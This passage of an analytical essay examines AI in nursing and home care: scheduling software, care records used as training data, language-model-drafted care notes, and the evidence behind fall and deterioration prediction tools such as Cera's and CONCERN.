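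Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarizes a Wired investigation and includes an account from Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader. She says she requested 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months, and more than half the time the software assigned her different ones, often on consecutive days. She also says that on some recent shifts she was the only experienced nurse among five, and the sickest patients had to wait while she helped junior colleagues with milder cases.

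We would expect these complaints if the cost calculation gave too little weight to rest and experience. Without a penalty for consecutive shifts, three in a row score the same as three spread over a week. A rule that counts nurses but ignores their years of experience would accept a ward with only one veteran. This is a guess about Timpani's settings, and HCA Healthcare (2025) presented the platform very differently, writing that it ensures "the right mix of experience levels" during shifts.

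The two sides also disagree about who decides. HCA says that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions. In a statement quoted by the news site Cardinal & Pine, it also said that nurses helped create the tool and that the tool does not use patient data. Susan's story suggests that leaders can have this authority on paper while nobody on the ward can make a final decision. Both accounts could be true if leaders have the power to change a schedule but too little time, or too few spare nurses, to do so. HCA could test this by using its own records to measure how often leaders change the proposed schedule and how long nurses wait for an answer.

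The assurance about patient data protects privacy, but it also means that Timpani cannot schedule around how ill patients are, so people must make that adjustment. Home care software without health data likewise can't give more weight to continuity in the week after a client's fall. Connecting it to visit notes would help, but would also give workers another reason to be careful about what they write, since a remark that a client was aggressive might lead the software to take the next three visits away from them or a colleague.

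Many nurses say they cannot override other systems that affect staffing. In *Risky Business*, a survey by the union National Nurses United, about half of nurses said their facilities used algorithms to rate how much care patients need. About two-thirds said the ratings did not match their own assessments, and 29 per cent said they could not override them. The union campaigns against these tools, and members who disliked them may have been more likely to respond. The union's dispute with HCA continues. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported that nurses planned to protest in Tampa on 2 December to demand that the company end its Palantir contracts. They claim the app is meant to cut staff.

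Nurses elsewhere have been more open to automated rosters. Those interviewed for *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* thought AI might be fairer than a human planner who has favourites. Nurse leaders cared mostly about efficiency and workload, and nurses mostly about rest and family life, but both groups wanted people to keep final responsibility for the schedule.

### Who measured the gains

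Companies make several claims for scheduling software, and only one of the systems below has an outside evaluator.

| System | Reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Timpani (hospitals) | Hundreds of hours saved for nursing leaders since 2023 | HCA Healthcare, its owner |
| ShiftCare (home care) | Less travel, fuller use of workers' time, the same worker when possible | ShiftCare, its vendor, as aims |
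| ShiftMatch.AI (home care) | More shifts filled and less overtime | Its vendor, in *For Agencies* |
| Carina (home care) | Good matches between clients and workers | PHI's *Making the Right Match* (2025), an independent evaluation |

The time leaders save may become extra work for nurses. The nurses who spoke to Wired said they now spend more time trying to trade shifts and appeal against schedules. A fair count would subtract this extra time from the time leaders save. A claim of "more visits covered" could also overstate the benefit, because Teambridge's visit by a worker without dementia training would count as covered.

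Carina is a non-profit website in Washington State where Medicaid clients who direct their own care find workers. PHI, an American organisation that studies the direct care workforce, examined it using administrative and platform data from 2018 to 2024, more than 25,000 survey responses collected in the app, and surveys and interviews with nearly 600 workers and clients. PHI's *New Study Shows Caregiving Matching Platform Dramatically Improves Jobs* (2025) reports notable success in making good matches. This evidence is much stronger than a vendor's page, but it concerns a system that helps people find each other. Clients who hire their own workers can choose to wait longer for someone they know. PHI's result therefore can't be applied to software that reassigns visits each morning to save travel.

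In England, King's College London's *Care Work Community of Practice webinar* presented work on AI-powered optimisation in home care, with one speaker from Torbay Council and two from the supplier, AI Dimension. Local authorities that pay for care by the visit could gain a great deal if workers drove less. But a supplier and its customer both have an interest in reporting success, and travel time alone would not show whether clients kept seeing the same workers. An evaluation would need to report how many different workers each client saw before and after the optimisation, along with miles and visits.

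One measured link between scheduling and clients' health comes from nursing homes. Kossek and co-authors (2020) compared how American homes scheduled staff, including how far managers followed formal rules and how far they improvised around workers' lives. An exploratory analysis showed a "suggestive link" between improvised scheduling and fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when someone lies or sits too long in one position. Staff who get the time off they need may stay longer and know residents better, but it is just as possible that well-run homes are both flexible with their staff and careful about turning residents. Because the analysis was exploratory, the link is worth testing but too weak to justify a particular continuity charge. It does suggest that an agency should be slow to remove a coordinator's freedom to adjust the schedule.

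Scheduling software makes it easier to test continuity properly. An agency could set the continuity penalty at 10 minutes in a randomly chosen half of its branches and 30 minutes in the rest, then compare hospital admissions, missed visits, workers' calls about clients, and staff turnover. If 10 per cent of clients go to hospital in six months and better continuity cuts that to 9 per cent, a standard trial would need about 13,500 clients in each group to detect the difference, and more if whole branches were randomised together. Only the largest companies, or several agencies sharing a vendor, could run a trial that size. A smaller trial could measure a more frequent outcome, such as how often a nurse finds a change in a client's health that the last worker to visit had not reported.

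## Studies of care records as training data

Scheduling software needs little more than a record of who visited whom and when. Software that predicts illness also needs an account of how the client was, which usually only the care worker can give. Developers train predictive software on past visit records. Each training example pairs the recorded information about a client with a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as a hospital visit within the next two weeks.

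### From a cup of tea to a training example

A worker might leave a morning visit thinking, "she left her tea and would not look at me," about a client who on other days finishes the pot and talks throughout. The table shows what might remain of this observation at each stage.

| Stage | What might remain | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's memory | A full cup, a client who turned away, and how she behaves on other days | Anything the worker missed |
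| Tick-box | "Drink provided: yes" | Whether she drank it |
| Free-text note | "Quiet today, left tea" | That she avoided this worker's eye, and that both things are unusual |
| Label | "No hospital visit within 14 days" | Whatever a nurse found and treated at home |
| Model input | A few numbers, or the text of the latest note | Who wrote the note and how well she knew the client |

Task lists mostly record what care workers do. A tick for making tea is accurate if the worker made it, but recording how the client responded requires a separate box. An agency could add one for "drank less than usual", but a worker on her first visit would have to guess because she wouldn't know how much the client usually drinks.

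Models differ in how they process the note. Many older models accept only a fixed list of numbers, so developers first sort the text into categories, and "quiet" and "would not look at me" may both become "low mood". A language model can process the sentence itself and may well treat withdrawal as a warning sign. It can also compare today's note with last month's if the developer supplies the older notes and somebody recorded in them that the client usually talks.

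Less obviously, the label also hides risks that workers have helped to avert. If a worker rings the office, a nurse finds an infection that afternoon, and antibiotics keep the client out of hospital, the visit is labelled "no hospital visit", just as it would be for a client who was merely tired. In an invented example, 20 of 100 such mornings would end in hospital if nobody acted, and workers' calls prevent ten of those admissions. The recorded risk is then 10 per cent, so a model trained on the records will estimate the risk at half of what it would be if nobody acted. That estimate is correct only as long as workers go on ringing. If the agency tells them to ring only when the score is high, admissions will rise back towards 20.

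A developer could choose a better label, such as whether a nurse who examined the client found something to treat. The agency would have to log the call, the examination and the result together. Clients nobody called about would still have no label.

### Knowledge that stays between two people

Care workers could write down much more of what they know than they do. *Data Work of Frontline Care Workers* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes Grandma C, a resident of a Shanghai care facility who had serious dementia and often refused to eat. Staff found that she would usually eat if they told her it would make her grandson happy. The facility's electronic record had more than 300 items on each resident but no place for this, though one line of text would have passed it on to any new worker.

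Some knowledge depends on the relationship between worker and client. "Would not look at me" means something to a worker because the client usually does look at her. A stranger who gets no eye contact learns very little, even with a note describing the client as friendly, because many people avoid a stranger's eye. A client may also tell only a worker she trusts that she is afraid of falling. Software can store that once the worker has written it down, but it can't obtain what the client would have confided next if the agency sends somebody new. An agency that treats good notes as a substitute for continuity of care will gradually lose the observations that made the notes good.

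Workers could write down some of what they know but prefer to say it. Staff interviewed for *Is it recorded in the notes?*, about care in the last weeks of life, kept much of what they knew about patients in their heads. They repeated patients' words to colleagues to convey how a patient was feeling. One said it was hard to cover for each other because "there's only so much you can document". A model trained on these teams' records would not learn from those conversations.

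### Recorded talk set against the notes

A research team at Columbia University found it hard to persuade American home health nurses to let them record visits. The team's leader, Maryam Zolnoori, told the trade outlet Home Health Care News (2023) that the nurses said they already documented everything.

In a pilot study, Song, Zolnoori and colleagues (2022) transcribed 22 recorded nursing visits to 15 patients and compared the transcripts with the electronic records of the same visits. The records omitted about half of the health problems discussed and about a fifth of the nurses' interventions. The sample is small, and some omissions were probably sensible, since a nurse need not write up an old complaint at every visit. But the nurses were trained professionals whose job includes documentation, so home care workers with a task list and a small text box probably leave out at least as much.

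The team then recorded 126 encounters with 47 patients, eight of whom later went to an emergency department or were hospitalized, according to the Columbia University School of Nursing. It combined features of the conversations with nurses' notes and a standard assessment that American home health agencies complete. Home Health Care News reported that sadness, anxiety and long silences marked the higher-risk patients. With only eight such patients, one or two unusually quiet people could have produced that pattern, so these signs need testing in a larger study.

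*Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* (2025) used recordings of 160 home care visits, averaging about half an hour each. A language model turned the conversations into notes and then into a health score, and a separate audio model described each patient's emotion, energy and possible discomfort or fatigue. If these methods prove reliable, they might capture the client's flat voice and her silence, which the note about the tea leaves out. They would miss the full cup and the averted face unless somebody mentioned them aloud.

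Interview studies suggest that omissions from care records follow a pattern. A hospital nurse interviewed for *Caring for Patients and Technological Competency* said that staff mainly document physical needs, such as washing, feeding and dressing wounds, and document social and psychological aspects "only partially". Park (2026) found that structured documentation in home-based care filters out contextual knowledge. Home health aides also do much work that no system records. Ming, Kuo and colleagues (2023) call this invisible work in *I Go Beyond and Beyond*.

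Even physical needs can be poorly recorded. In *Lack of focus on nutrition and documentation in nursing homes*, 14 professionals from nursing homes and home care described inconsistent routines for recording how people ate and drank. Staff relied on experience for daily decisions, and colleagues used basic terms such as "care plan" differently. A model trained on such records could easily misclassify a difference between two workers' recording habits as a change in a client's appetite.

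### Records written to satisfy the system

Missing entries in care records do less damage than invented ones, because a developer can at least see that a box is empty. Sun and colleagues found both in Shanghai, where they studied izhaohu, a company that runs small "intelligent" care facilities with sensors in the beds and software that draws up care plans. The researchers watched one facility around the clock for three weeks, where a slogan on the wall told staff to follow the data if there were any, and otherwise to follow the chief executive. They also interviewed 19 care workers, five doctors and nurses, and eight relatives.

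Sensors captured only part of the data the system required, so care workers entered the rest by hand. For each meal they had to record the amounts of staple food, soup, meat and vegetables, how long the resident took and whether she ate unaided. One worker pointed out that, with dozens of residents, anyone who recorded this as it happened would have no time for anything else. Some workers wrote vital signs in a notebook and copied them into the system after their shift. More often, they filled in the forms from memory or improvised.

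The resulting sheet had almost the same entries for one resident throughout. They described her sleep as "general" and recorded that she ate everything at all three meals and drank the same amount of water. In records like this, "ate everything" would appear just before an illness as often as at any other time, so a model trained on them would rightly learn to ignore it. The data would look complete, but adding more of it would not help.

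Workers also had a reason to hide accidents, because managers used the same system to calculate performance from accident rates, complaints and response times. An alert that nobody checked within five minutes turned red. Sun and colleagues report that workers sometimes concealed a resident's accident because it would count as "bad data". If a developer used the accident records as labels, residents whose accidents were concealed would be wrongly labelled as having had none.

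Other corrections made the data more accurate. In the family app, one woman saw an alarming number of overnight calls from her mother's bed. The worker on duty explained that the mother, who had dementia, had mistaken the call button for a new toy, and then corrected the record. A penalty for manual edits would have discouraged that correction.

The care workers kept better records for themselves. One diary described how staff got Grandma Ye, who had a mental illness, to eat by playing Christian songs at mealtimes and saying that the food came from the Lord. Other workers photographed small improvements, such as a man feeding himself again, and brought the pictures to staff meetings. One worker complained that the official system tracked only physical measures, which decline in very old people no matter what staff do. Doctors also wanted more detail. One considered "mobility difficulty" useless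 without a note of whether the resident could stand, walk ten feet or reach the toilet alone.

Workers wrote the notebooks willingly because the notebooks belonged to them and had no effect on their scores. These would appeal to a developer looking for training data, but if managers began to read and count the entries, the notebooks might come to resemble the official forms.

The study covered one facility run by one company, where staff had colleagues to talk to. Home care workers in other countries face different pressures, but the incentive to copy the previous day's entry exists wherever a form is long, compulsory and rarely read.

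### Turning hunches into survey answers

A decade ago, the American company Care at Hand tried collecting workers' observations more directly, by asking for them. Its chief executive, Andrey Ostrovsky, was the lead author of *Predicting 30- to 120-Day Readmission Risk among Medicare Fee-for-Service Patients* (2016), which addressed a difficulty with sending non-medical workers to people just out of hospital. These workers cost less than nurses, but somebody has to decide when they should escalate a case to a clinician.

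In a Massachusetts programme, trained health coaches visited and telephoned recently discharged patients to spot any decline, according to a Maryland Department of Health profile. At each contact, the coach answered 15 questions in an app, according to Pharmacy Times' *Mobile apps may reduce hospital readmission in specialty pharmacy patients*. The questions were in everyday language and took two to five minutes to answer, and the software varied them between surveys according to the patient's likely risks. If the answers suggested a raised risk of readmission, the app alerted a nurse care manager, who followed up within 24 hours.

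The trade outlet McKnight's called the survey a "smart" version of the Stop and Watch form from nursing homes. It improved on a free-text note by prompting the coach to think about things she might not have mentioned and by requiring a named nurse to respond. But a coach whose patient would not look at her had to find a question that came close to describing this.

The evidence of benefit is weak. The agency compared readmissions with the three months before the project, when 17.6 per cent of patients returned to hospital within 30 days. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the survey from the effects of the visits, the phone calls and the nurse's attention. The man selling the software also helped write the research. KFF Health News' *Using Data To Help Home Health Workers Manage Patients’ Conditions*, which followed a worker carrying the app on a tablet, reported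 sceptics' objection that few studies had confirmed its accuracy.

In the early 2010s, Naoshi Uchihira and other Japanese researchers built a voice messaging system that let nurses and care staff speak observations into a portable device as they made them, without stopping work. Software tagged each message and sent it to colleagues likely to need it. Workers chose what to report and used their own words, so a remark like "she would not look at me" could have reached colleagues unchanged.

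Later work built on both approaches. The 2019 study in which home care aides recorded a few simple items by smartphone kept the short survey but replaced hand-written questions about risk with machine learning. Language models then made it possible to process ordinary speech. *From Generic to Personalized* (Kletter and Koeszegi, 2026) cites a 2024 project in which Hamdhana and colleagues used speech recognition and a language model to extract care records from visiting nurses' conversations. With such systems, the worker no longer has to decide which remarks are worth storing, because the software processes everything she and the client say.

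### When a language model writes the note

Koeszegi (2026) reports the most detailed test with care workers, a 15-month project in Austria to design a system that writes care notes from recordings. Twenty-four care workers and 19 nursing home residents took part. After four staged conversations to test feasibility, the team recorded 40 real ones. Every summary contained something useful for the care record, but also something inaccurate or irrelevant. Some summaries included conclusions that the conversation did not support.

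Kletter and Koeszegi then ran an adapted version in one care home for 22 weeks. A worker wore a clip-on recorder while she helped a resident, then uploaded the file on a small touchscreen and assigned it to the resident. Software transcribed the speech and estimated who was speaking. A language model then wrote seven bullet points, ending with "additional observations". The worker edited this draft before copying it into the home's own system.

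Two workers rated 17 of these reports and considered, on average, about three-quarters of the content usable. The main source of error was the position of the recorder, which picked up the worker clearly but the soft-spoken resident badly. As a result, the model put facts about the worker into the resident's note. In eight reports the researchers examined closely, about a quarter of the lines contained facts about the worker, and in most cases the model had mixed them up with information about the resident. For example, if a worker mentioned her own sore back to keep a conversation going, the model could record that the resident had back pain.

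To reduce these errors, the researchers had software build a profile of one worker from her past transcripts, so that the model could distinguish facts about her from facts about the resident. Errors fell from 15 to 10, but the profile included her marital status, family relationships, pet and signs of exhaustion from a heavy workload. A system meant to record residents had collected personal information about an employee, and some care workers already feared that their employer would use the recordings to monitor them. Kletter and Koeszegi propose letting workers edit their own profiles and strictly limiting who can access them.

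For one report, the model received only its instructions and no conversation, because the computer had run out of memory during transcription. The resulting note recorded no complaints, pain, changes in mood or behaviour, or unmet needs. The worker rated its quality four out of five and judged 90 per cent of it usable. Only four of the other 16 reports had a higher share judged usable.

She may have been right that the resident was well, since most days are uneventful. The danger is on other days, such as the morning of the untouched tea, when the same note would have been fluent and plausible but wrong. The worker would have had to notice that something was missing, which people find harder than spotting a false statement.

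The Austrian system used Gemma 3, an open model from 2025 that is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Current models would probably make fewer wrong inferences, and better microphones would help with the mix-ups. But neither would capture what nobody said, and Kletter and Koeszegi acknowledge that recordings miss non-verbal cues.

### Who corrects the draft

Usually only the worker can correct the note, because she was the only one in the room with the client. In the Austrian trial, workers made no more than about one edit for every five words in half of the reports. This could mean that the drafts were good, but the workers probably kept much of whatever text they received first. When the researchers generated new drafts from the same recordings with different instructions, these shared much less wording with the workers' final notes. On a scale where 1 means identical wording,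 overlap was 0.68 for the original drafts, 0.44 for new drafts that used the worker's profile, and about 0.33 for other versions.

Kletter and Koeszegi suggest several reasons. Workers were short of time, and many wrote in a second language and may have trusted the model's German over their own. The corrected notes often had better content than the drafts but also new spelling mistakes. A home care worker would have the same difficulties, and she might also be checking the morning's draft from her car after six more visits.

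British social workers, who assess people's needs and arrange care, already use AI transcription widely. According to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited by CARE (2026), 85 local authorities use it in social care. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). Interviewees reported saving time on paperwork and having better working lives, and they thought the tools improved their relationships with the people they helped.

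*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports disagreement about how accurate AI transcription tools were and who was responsible for checking their accuracy. CARE writes that some official records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that poorly reviewed notes could have serious consequences. *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026) adds that social workers bear full responsibility for these notes despite a lack of training and guidance.

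A missing suicide warning is much harder to find than a false one, which is alarming enough for somebody to query. Social workers have difficulty agreeing on how to check AI notes, despite their professional training and long experience of writing records. This is a bad sign for home care, where most workers have neither the training nor the experience.

The client could also correct the draft record. A Dutch community nurse interviewed for *Patient participation in electronic nursing documentation* recalled that paper files had forced nurses to write their reports in the patient's home. Electronic records let them write later, "but then you haven't involved your patient in the documenting." But other nurses in the study found that patients with access to an online portal gave more directions about what to record. A worker who showed the draft to the client before leaving might learn that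 "declined tea" should read "tea was cold". This would take a few minutes of a visit that an agency may already pay for by the minute, and it would not suit a client with advanced dementia.

Mistakes that get past these checks may end up in training data. If an agency later trains a model on its approved notes, each "no change in mood" that a worker let through becomes an example of a correct note. The Shanghai sheets could be spotted because they repeated the same words every day. A language model can vary its phrasing, which would make it much harder for a developer to tell which notes rest on an observation.

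### Whether writing is part of noticing

Kletter and Koeszegi worry that workers who only approve drafts may think less about the care they give and come to know residents less well. They did not measure this, and the research they draw on concerns other kinds of writing, such as essays. A worker with no form to fill in might instead get to know a client better by spending the last ten minutes of a visit talking to them.

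In the Shanghai study, filling in the meal sheets took little thought, so workers would lose no skill if software took it over. But they used the diaries and staff discussions to compare what each had seen, try something and find out whether it worked, as they did when Grandma Ye refused to eat. If software wrote those accounts, workers might well do less of that problem-solving.

Dictation may be a sensible compromise. The Austrian system let workers record their own summary after the visit instead of recording the conversation. The worker still has to decide what mattered, and she can mention that a client turned their face away. The client is also not recorded while being washed. The software then handles the typing and grammar, which second-language writers find hardest.

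Kletter and Koeszegi recommend occasionally asking workers to recall details before they approve a draft. Somebody would have to read the replies, and workers would soon learn to type "nothing" if a question appeared at every visit.

An agency could test the effect on workers. The same workers would write their own notes in some weeks, dictate them in others and correct drafts made from recordings in the rest. A few days after a visit, a researcher would ask each worker, without warning or access to the record, how the client had been and what had changed. The researcher would then compare the answers with the results of a nurse's examination on the day of the visit.

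## Evaluations of AI that predicts risk from care records

Cera, a home care company based in London, predicts falls and hospital admissions from care workers' incomplete visit records. England's health service has promoted Cera's tools nationwide, but most of the evidence for them comes from Cera and a consultancy that helped build them. Better evidence that software can use carers' judgment comes from American hospitals, where a system called CONCERN analyses how nurses fill in their charts.

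### From the Concern Predictor to the falls tool

NHS England's *Predictive analytics to assess risk and trigger care interventions*, a case study by the body that runs the English health service, describes Cera's early tool, the Concern Predictor. It worked in four steps:

1. The worker filed a report after each visit.
2. Software that Cera had trained on 68,000 annotated care records analysed the report, including health observations and free text. For the text it used sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative the wording is.
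3. The software estimated the client's risk of a fall or a hospital admission.
4. If the estimate triggered an alert, a regional manager compared it with the worker's written report and decided whether to change the client's care or involve another agency.

Sentiment is a crude measure of concern. "Lovely chat, too tired for lunch again" sounds cheerful but describes a bad sign. A manager who reads the report can correct for this, and may also find an innocent explanation, such as grandchildren who kept the client up late. But this is not an independent check, because the alert came from the same report.

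Between November 2019 and June 2020 the tool flagged 715 risks, about three a day among the 450 to 500 people it covered daily. NHS England reports that managers and workers addressed these risks. It doesn't say how many flagged clients were actually falling ill, how many had workers who had already called the office, or how many clients fell without an alert.

In August 2023 Cera launched a tool to predict falls. Digital Health's *Cera launches new Fall Prediction AI with 83% accuracy* (2023) reported that it could do so up to a week ahead from entries in care records, such as poor sleep or a change in mood. The article also reported that the software did not replace any human task and still needed a carer to visit.

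In March 2025, NHS England's *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses* put the accuracy of Cera's software at 97 per cent. Staff were using the software in more than 2 million visits a month. According to the announcement, it raised as many as 5,000 high-risk alerts a day, prevented up to 2,000 falls and hospital admissions a day, and cut hospitalisations by up to 70 per cent.

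Two million visits a month is about 66,000 a day, so 5,000 alerts a day would mean one for every 13 visits. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 800 hours of staff time a day. Comparing each alert with the worker's report is easy at three alerts a day but much harder at 5,000.

The claim of 2,000 prevented falls and admissions a day is hard to believe. *Impact of Predictive Modelling and Application of Preventative Measures* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract by Cera's staff, reported that the company had 16,000 clients and estimated that those at moderate or high risk had up to a 6 per cent chance of falling in any week. If every client had that chance, about 960 would fall each week, or fewer than 140 a day. Cera has grown since, and the claim also covers admissions for illness, but these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

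### What 97 per cent accuracy can mean

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, including predictions that nothing will happen. Few clients fall in any one week, so even a useless tool can score well.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 clients fall. A tool predicts 80 per cent of these falls, or 240, and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 9,700 clients, or 291. Of its 531 alerts, 45 per cent are correct, and its overall accuracy is 96.5 per cent. A tool that never raises an alert would be 97 per cent accurate, because it would be right about all 9,700 clients who don't fall.

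Cera's published results look very different from this example. A second conference abstract, *Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024), describes a model that uses care plans, daily visit reports and medication records. The model had 83 per cent accuracy and caught 61 per cent of falls (its recall). The abstract does not report precision, the share of alerts that were right. The last row of the table estimates precision by assuming that 3 per cent of clients fall in a week.

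| Tool | Falls caught, out of 300 | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 3% | 240 | 291 | 45% | 96.5% |
| Never alerts | 0 | 0 | None raised | 97% |
| Cera's published recall and accuracy | 183 | 1,583 | 10% | 83% |

If 6 per cent of clients fall and the accuracy and recall stay the same, about one alert in five is right.

The 83 per cent figure dates from August 2023, and Cera repeated it in November 2024, four months before NHS England announced 97 per cent. The announcement cites no study for the higher figure. The model may have improved, or the two figures may measure different things. Cera could also have raised accuracy towards 97 per cent by setting a higher threshold for alerts, which would produce fewer false alerts but also miss more falls.

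Uncommon events cause the same difficulty for better-documented tools. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of a Machine Learning–Based eHealth System* describes a French tool that uses home care aides' smartphone reports to predict emergency department visits within 7 to 14 days and alerts a nurse coordinator. It catches 83 per cent of visits and wrongly flags 14 per cent of the other clients. In the 2019 smartphone study, a third of clients went to an emergency department over ten months, or roughly 2 per cent a fortnight. At that rate, the French tool would catch 166 of the 200 visits among 10,000 clients and wrongly flag 1,372 people, so about one alert in nine would be right.

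A tool that is right in one alert out of ten can still be useful. If 3 per cent of clients fall each week, a flagged client is more than three times as likely to fall as the average client. If the response is to ring the client's daughter or check the hall light, it is worth doing for ten clients to reach the one who would fall. But discouraging flagged clients from walking alone would take exercise and freedom from nine people who were not going to fall for every one who was.

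*The power of data to keep people well at home*, by Faculty, the London AI consultancy that built Cera's hospital admission algorithm, reports that the algorithm predicts 80 per cent of admissions up to a week ahead. This figure is also recall, which would reach 100 per cent if the algorithm flagged every client. The paper also reports that the algorithm was 2.6 times more accurate than clinicians, but not which clinicians or what information they had. This matters because a clinician working from the notes would be a much weaker comparison than a care worker who had visited the client that morning.

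The same page calls human intuition the "single best health observation measure" for predicting hospital admission. If that is right, the most useful information in Cera's records is the worker's sense that something is wrong.

### Fewer admissions than when?

The claim of up to 70 per cent fewer hospitalisations also traces back to Faculty. pharmaphorum's *Healthcare AI from Cera ‘could save NHS and UK £1bn a year’* reports a Faculty analysis that found 52 to 70 per cent fewer hospitalisations among clients over 65. Digital Health's *Cera AI-led social care forecast to save NHS £1bn a year* links this result to a study published in Sage Journals in December 2022 and adds that Faculty validated Cera's own analysis.

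The published paper that best fits this description reports a smaller effect. *A Retrospective Cohort Study* (Windle, Alam and colleagues, 2023) compared clients who joined Cera before and after it introduced digital care plans. In their first 30 days, 55 of 392 earlier clients (14.0 per cent) went to hospital, compared with 23 of 297 later ones (7.7 per cent), a relative fall of 45 per cent. The care plans did not include a prediction tool, though the paper suggested adding prediction later, so the study is better evidence for shared records than for AI.

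Cera employees were among the researchers, and the figures came from carers, clients, families and branch staff, not hospital records. A simple test on the counts gives a probability of about one in 100 that chance alone would produce a difference this large. The abstract gives a probability of less than one in 1,000, perhaps because the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Fewer hospital bed days account for less than 2 per cent of the £1 million a day that Faculty estimated Cera saves. Faculty credits Cera with 233 fewer emergency admissions and 1,210 fewer bed days a month. At £460 a bed day, that saves about £557,000 a month, out of an estimated total of £30 million. The rest has to come from sources such as fewer emergency visits and fewer moves into care homes. Without similar clients who did not use Cera for comparison, it is very hard to know how many would otherwise have moved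 into a care home.

In a small trial of Cera's falls tool, Heger and colleagues followed 614 clients at ten branches for six weeks. The software sorted clients by risk and sent daily alerts, and staff responded with fall-prevention tasks and prompt care plan reviews. Falls were 20 per cent lower than before.

A comparison group would help rule out several other explanations:

- Falls may have dropped everywhere in those weeks, for example because the weather improved.
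- Cera may have chosen clients who had recently fallen. Some people fall because of a passing infection or a new tablet, so a group chosen this way tends to fall less afterwards even if nobody does anything.
- Workers busy with new tasks may have recorded fewer minor falls.

Cera could have randomly chosen which branches got the tool first. If falls had dropped by 15 per cent in the branches still waiting, the tool could explain only a small part of the 20 per cent reduction. A third group of branches could have given the same reviews and tasks to clients whom workers picked. Reviewing care plans might account for the whole improvement, so this comparison would have tested whether the model's choices were better than the workers'.

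The pilot's reported p-value of 0.00003 also looks too small. If all 614 clients had a 6 per cent chance of falling every week, about 220 falls would be expected in six weeks, and a 20 per cent drop would leave about 177. Even if the earlier rate were known exactly, chance would produce a drop that large more than once in 1,000 trials. The calculation may have counted something other than falls, such as daily records.

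Weak study designs are common in this field. Before evaluating a fall detection device for care homes, researchers at Lancaster University reviewed earlier studies of such devices. Few had proper control groups. Most found fewer ambulance call-outs and hospitalisations, but no significant reduction in falls. The studies that reported fewer falls tended to be case studies, largely anecdotal reports or pilots without control groups.

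NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines, published *Falls* (2025) in April, a month after the NHS England announcement. The guideline's first recommendation is not to use falls risk prediction tools to predict a person's risk of falling. In community settings, it recommends asking people about recent falls and offering a full assessment to those who meet certain criteria, such as frailty or two falls in a year. The guideline doesn't name Cera or make an exception for daily alerts based on recent changes, though these may be more useful than a one-off questionnaire. NICE also lists whether assistive technologies reduce falls in the community as an open research question.

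Cera has kept expanding. City AM's *AI home care saves NHS and government over £1bn* later reported about 2.5 million visits a month and savings of more than £1.5 million a day, again based on Faculty's analysis. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of the falls tool or a study that supports the 97 per cent figure.

### Worry as a pattern in the chart

CONCERN stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). Hospital nurses check vital signs at set times, but a nurse who feels uneasy about a patient may check sooner or in the middle of the night, and may add a comment that no rule requires. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*, worried nurses "change how they measure the patient".

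A 2013 study, summarised in Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, found that the charts of patients who died had about one more optional comment and 6 to 10 more recorded vital signs within 48 hours than those of patients who survived.

CONCERN uses machine learning to turn such patterns into an hourly risk score. In a review for the website JournalFeed, Liu writes that it sorts patients into green, yellow and red for staff to see. The nurse doesn't have to explain her unease, so the system can pick up tacit knowledge that she would struggle to write down. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, note that other staff rarely look at nurses' comments in electronic records. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a number in red or clip a note to the front.

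The researchers then tested CONCERN in a year-long trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomised whole hospital units instead of individual patients, since staff who saw scores for some patients on a ward might treat the others differently. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 per cent in units with CONCERN and 0.95 per cent in units with usual care, a difference of four deaths per 1,000 admissions.

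Columbia University reports a 35.6 per cent lower risk of death, hospital stays 11.2 per cent shorter and a 7.5 per cent lower risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The raw death rates differ by 42 per cent, which need not match the 35.6 per cent figure because that figure compares the risk of dying at any given moment in hospital. CU Anschutz says in its summary that 12 per cent more patients left hospital alive. That can't be literally true, because more than 99 per cent survived in both groups, and the figure probably refers to how quickly patients went home.

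Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 per cent. The trial's published plan, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed these transfers among the outcomes the team hoped to reduce. The team now sees the rise as a sign that staff acted sooner, and the lower death rate supports this interpretation.

A follow-up analysis of 54 patients who later developed sepsis found that those transferred sooner after their score rose were less likely to die. But the sample was small, and doctors may have moved the more treatable patients first. Another analysis found fewer deaths among patients transferred from units using CONCERN, but this could be because staff had begun to transfer people who were less ill.

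The trial is much stronger evidence than anything published about Cera's tools because it had a randomised comparison group and measured deaths in hospital, which staff could hardly misrecord. The modelling approach also predicted deterioration in records from 208 American hospitals outside the original health systems, in a study whose researchers included two of CONCERN's leaders. Sarah Rossetti, the lead researcher, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs".

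CONCERN would not transfer easily to home care. In one study listed by Columbia University, nurses made hundreds of chart entries in a 12-hour shift, about one a minute. A home care worker may file one report per visit, and she returns when scheduled. Her closest equivalents to taking an extra blood pressure reading are staying late, ringing the office or adding a sentence to the note. Electronic visit verification (EVV) already records late departures, so a model could in principle learn from them. But if she has to justify every overrun, she has a reason to leave on time or log out before she has finished, and the model would lose that signal.

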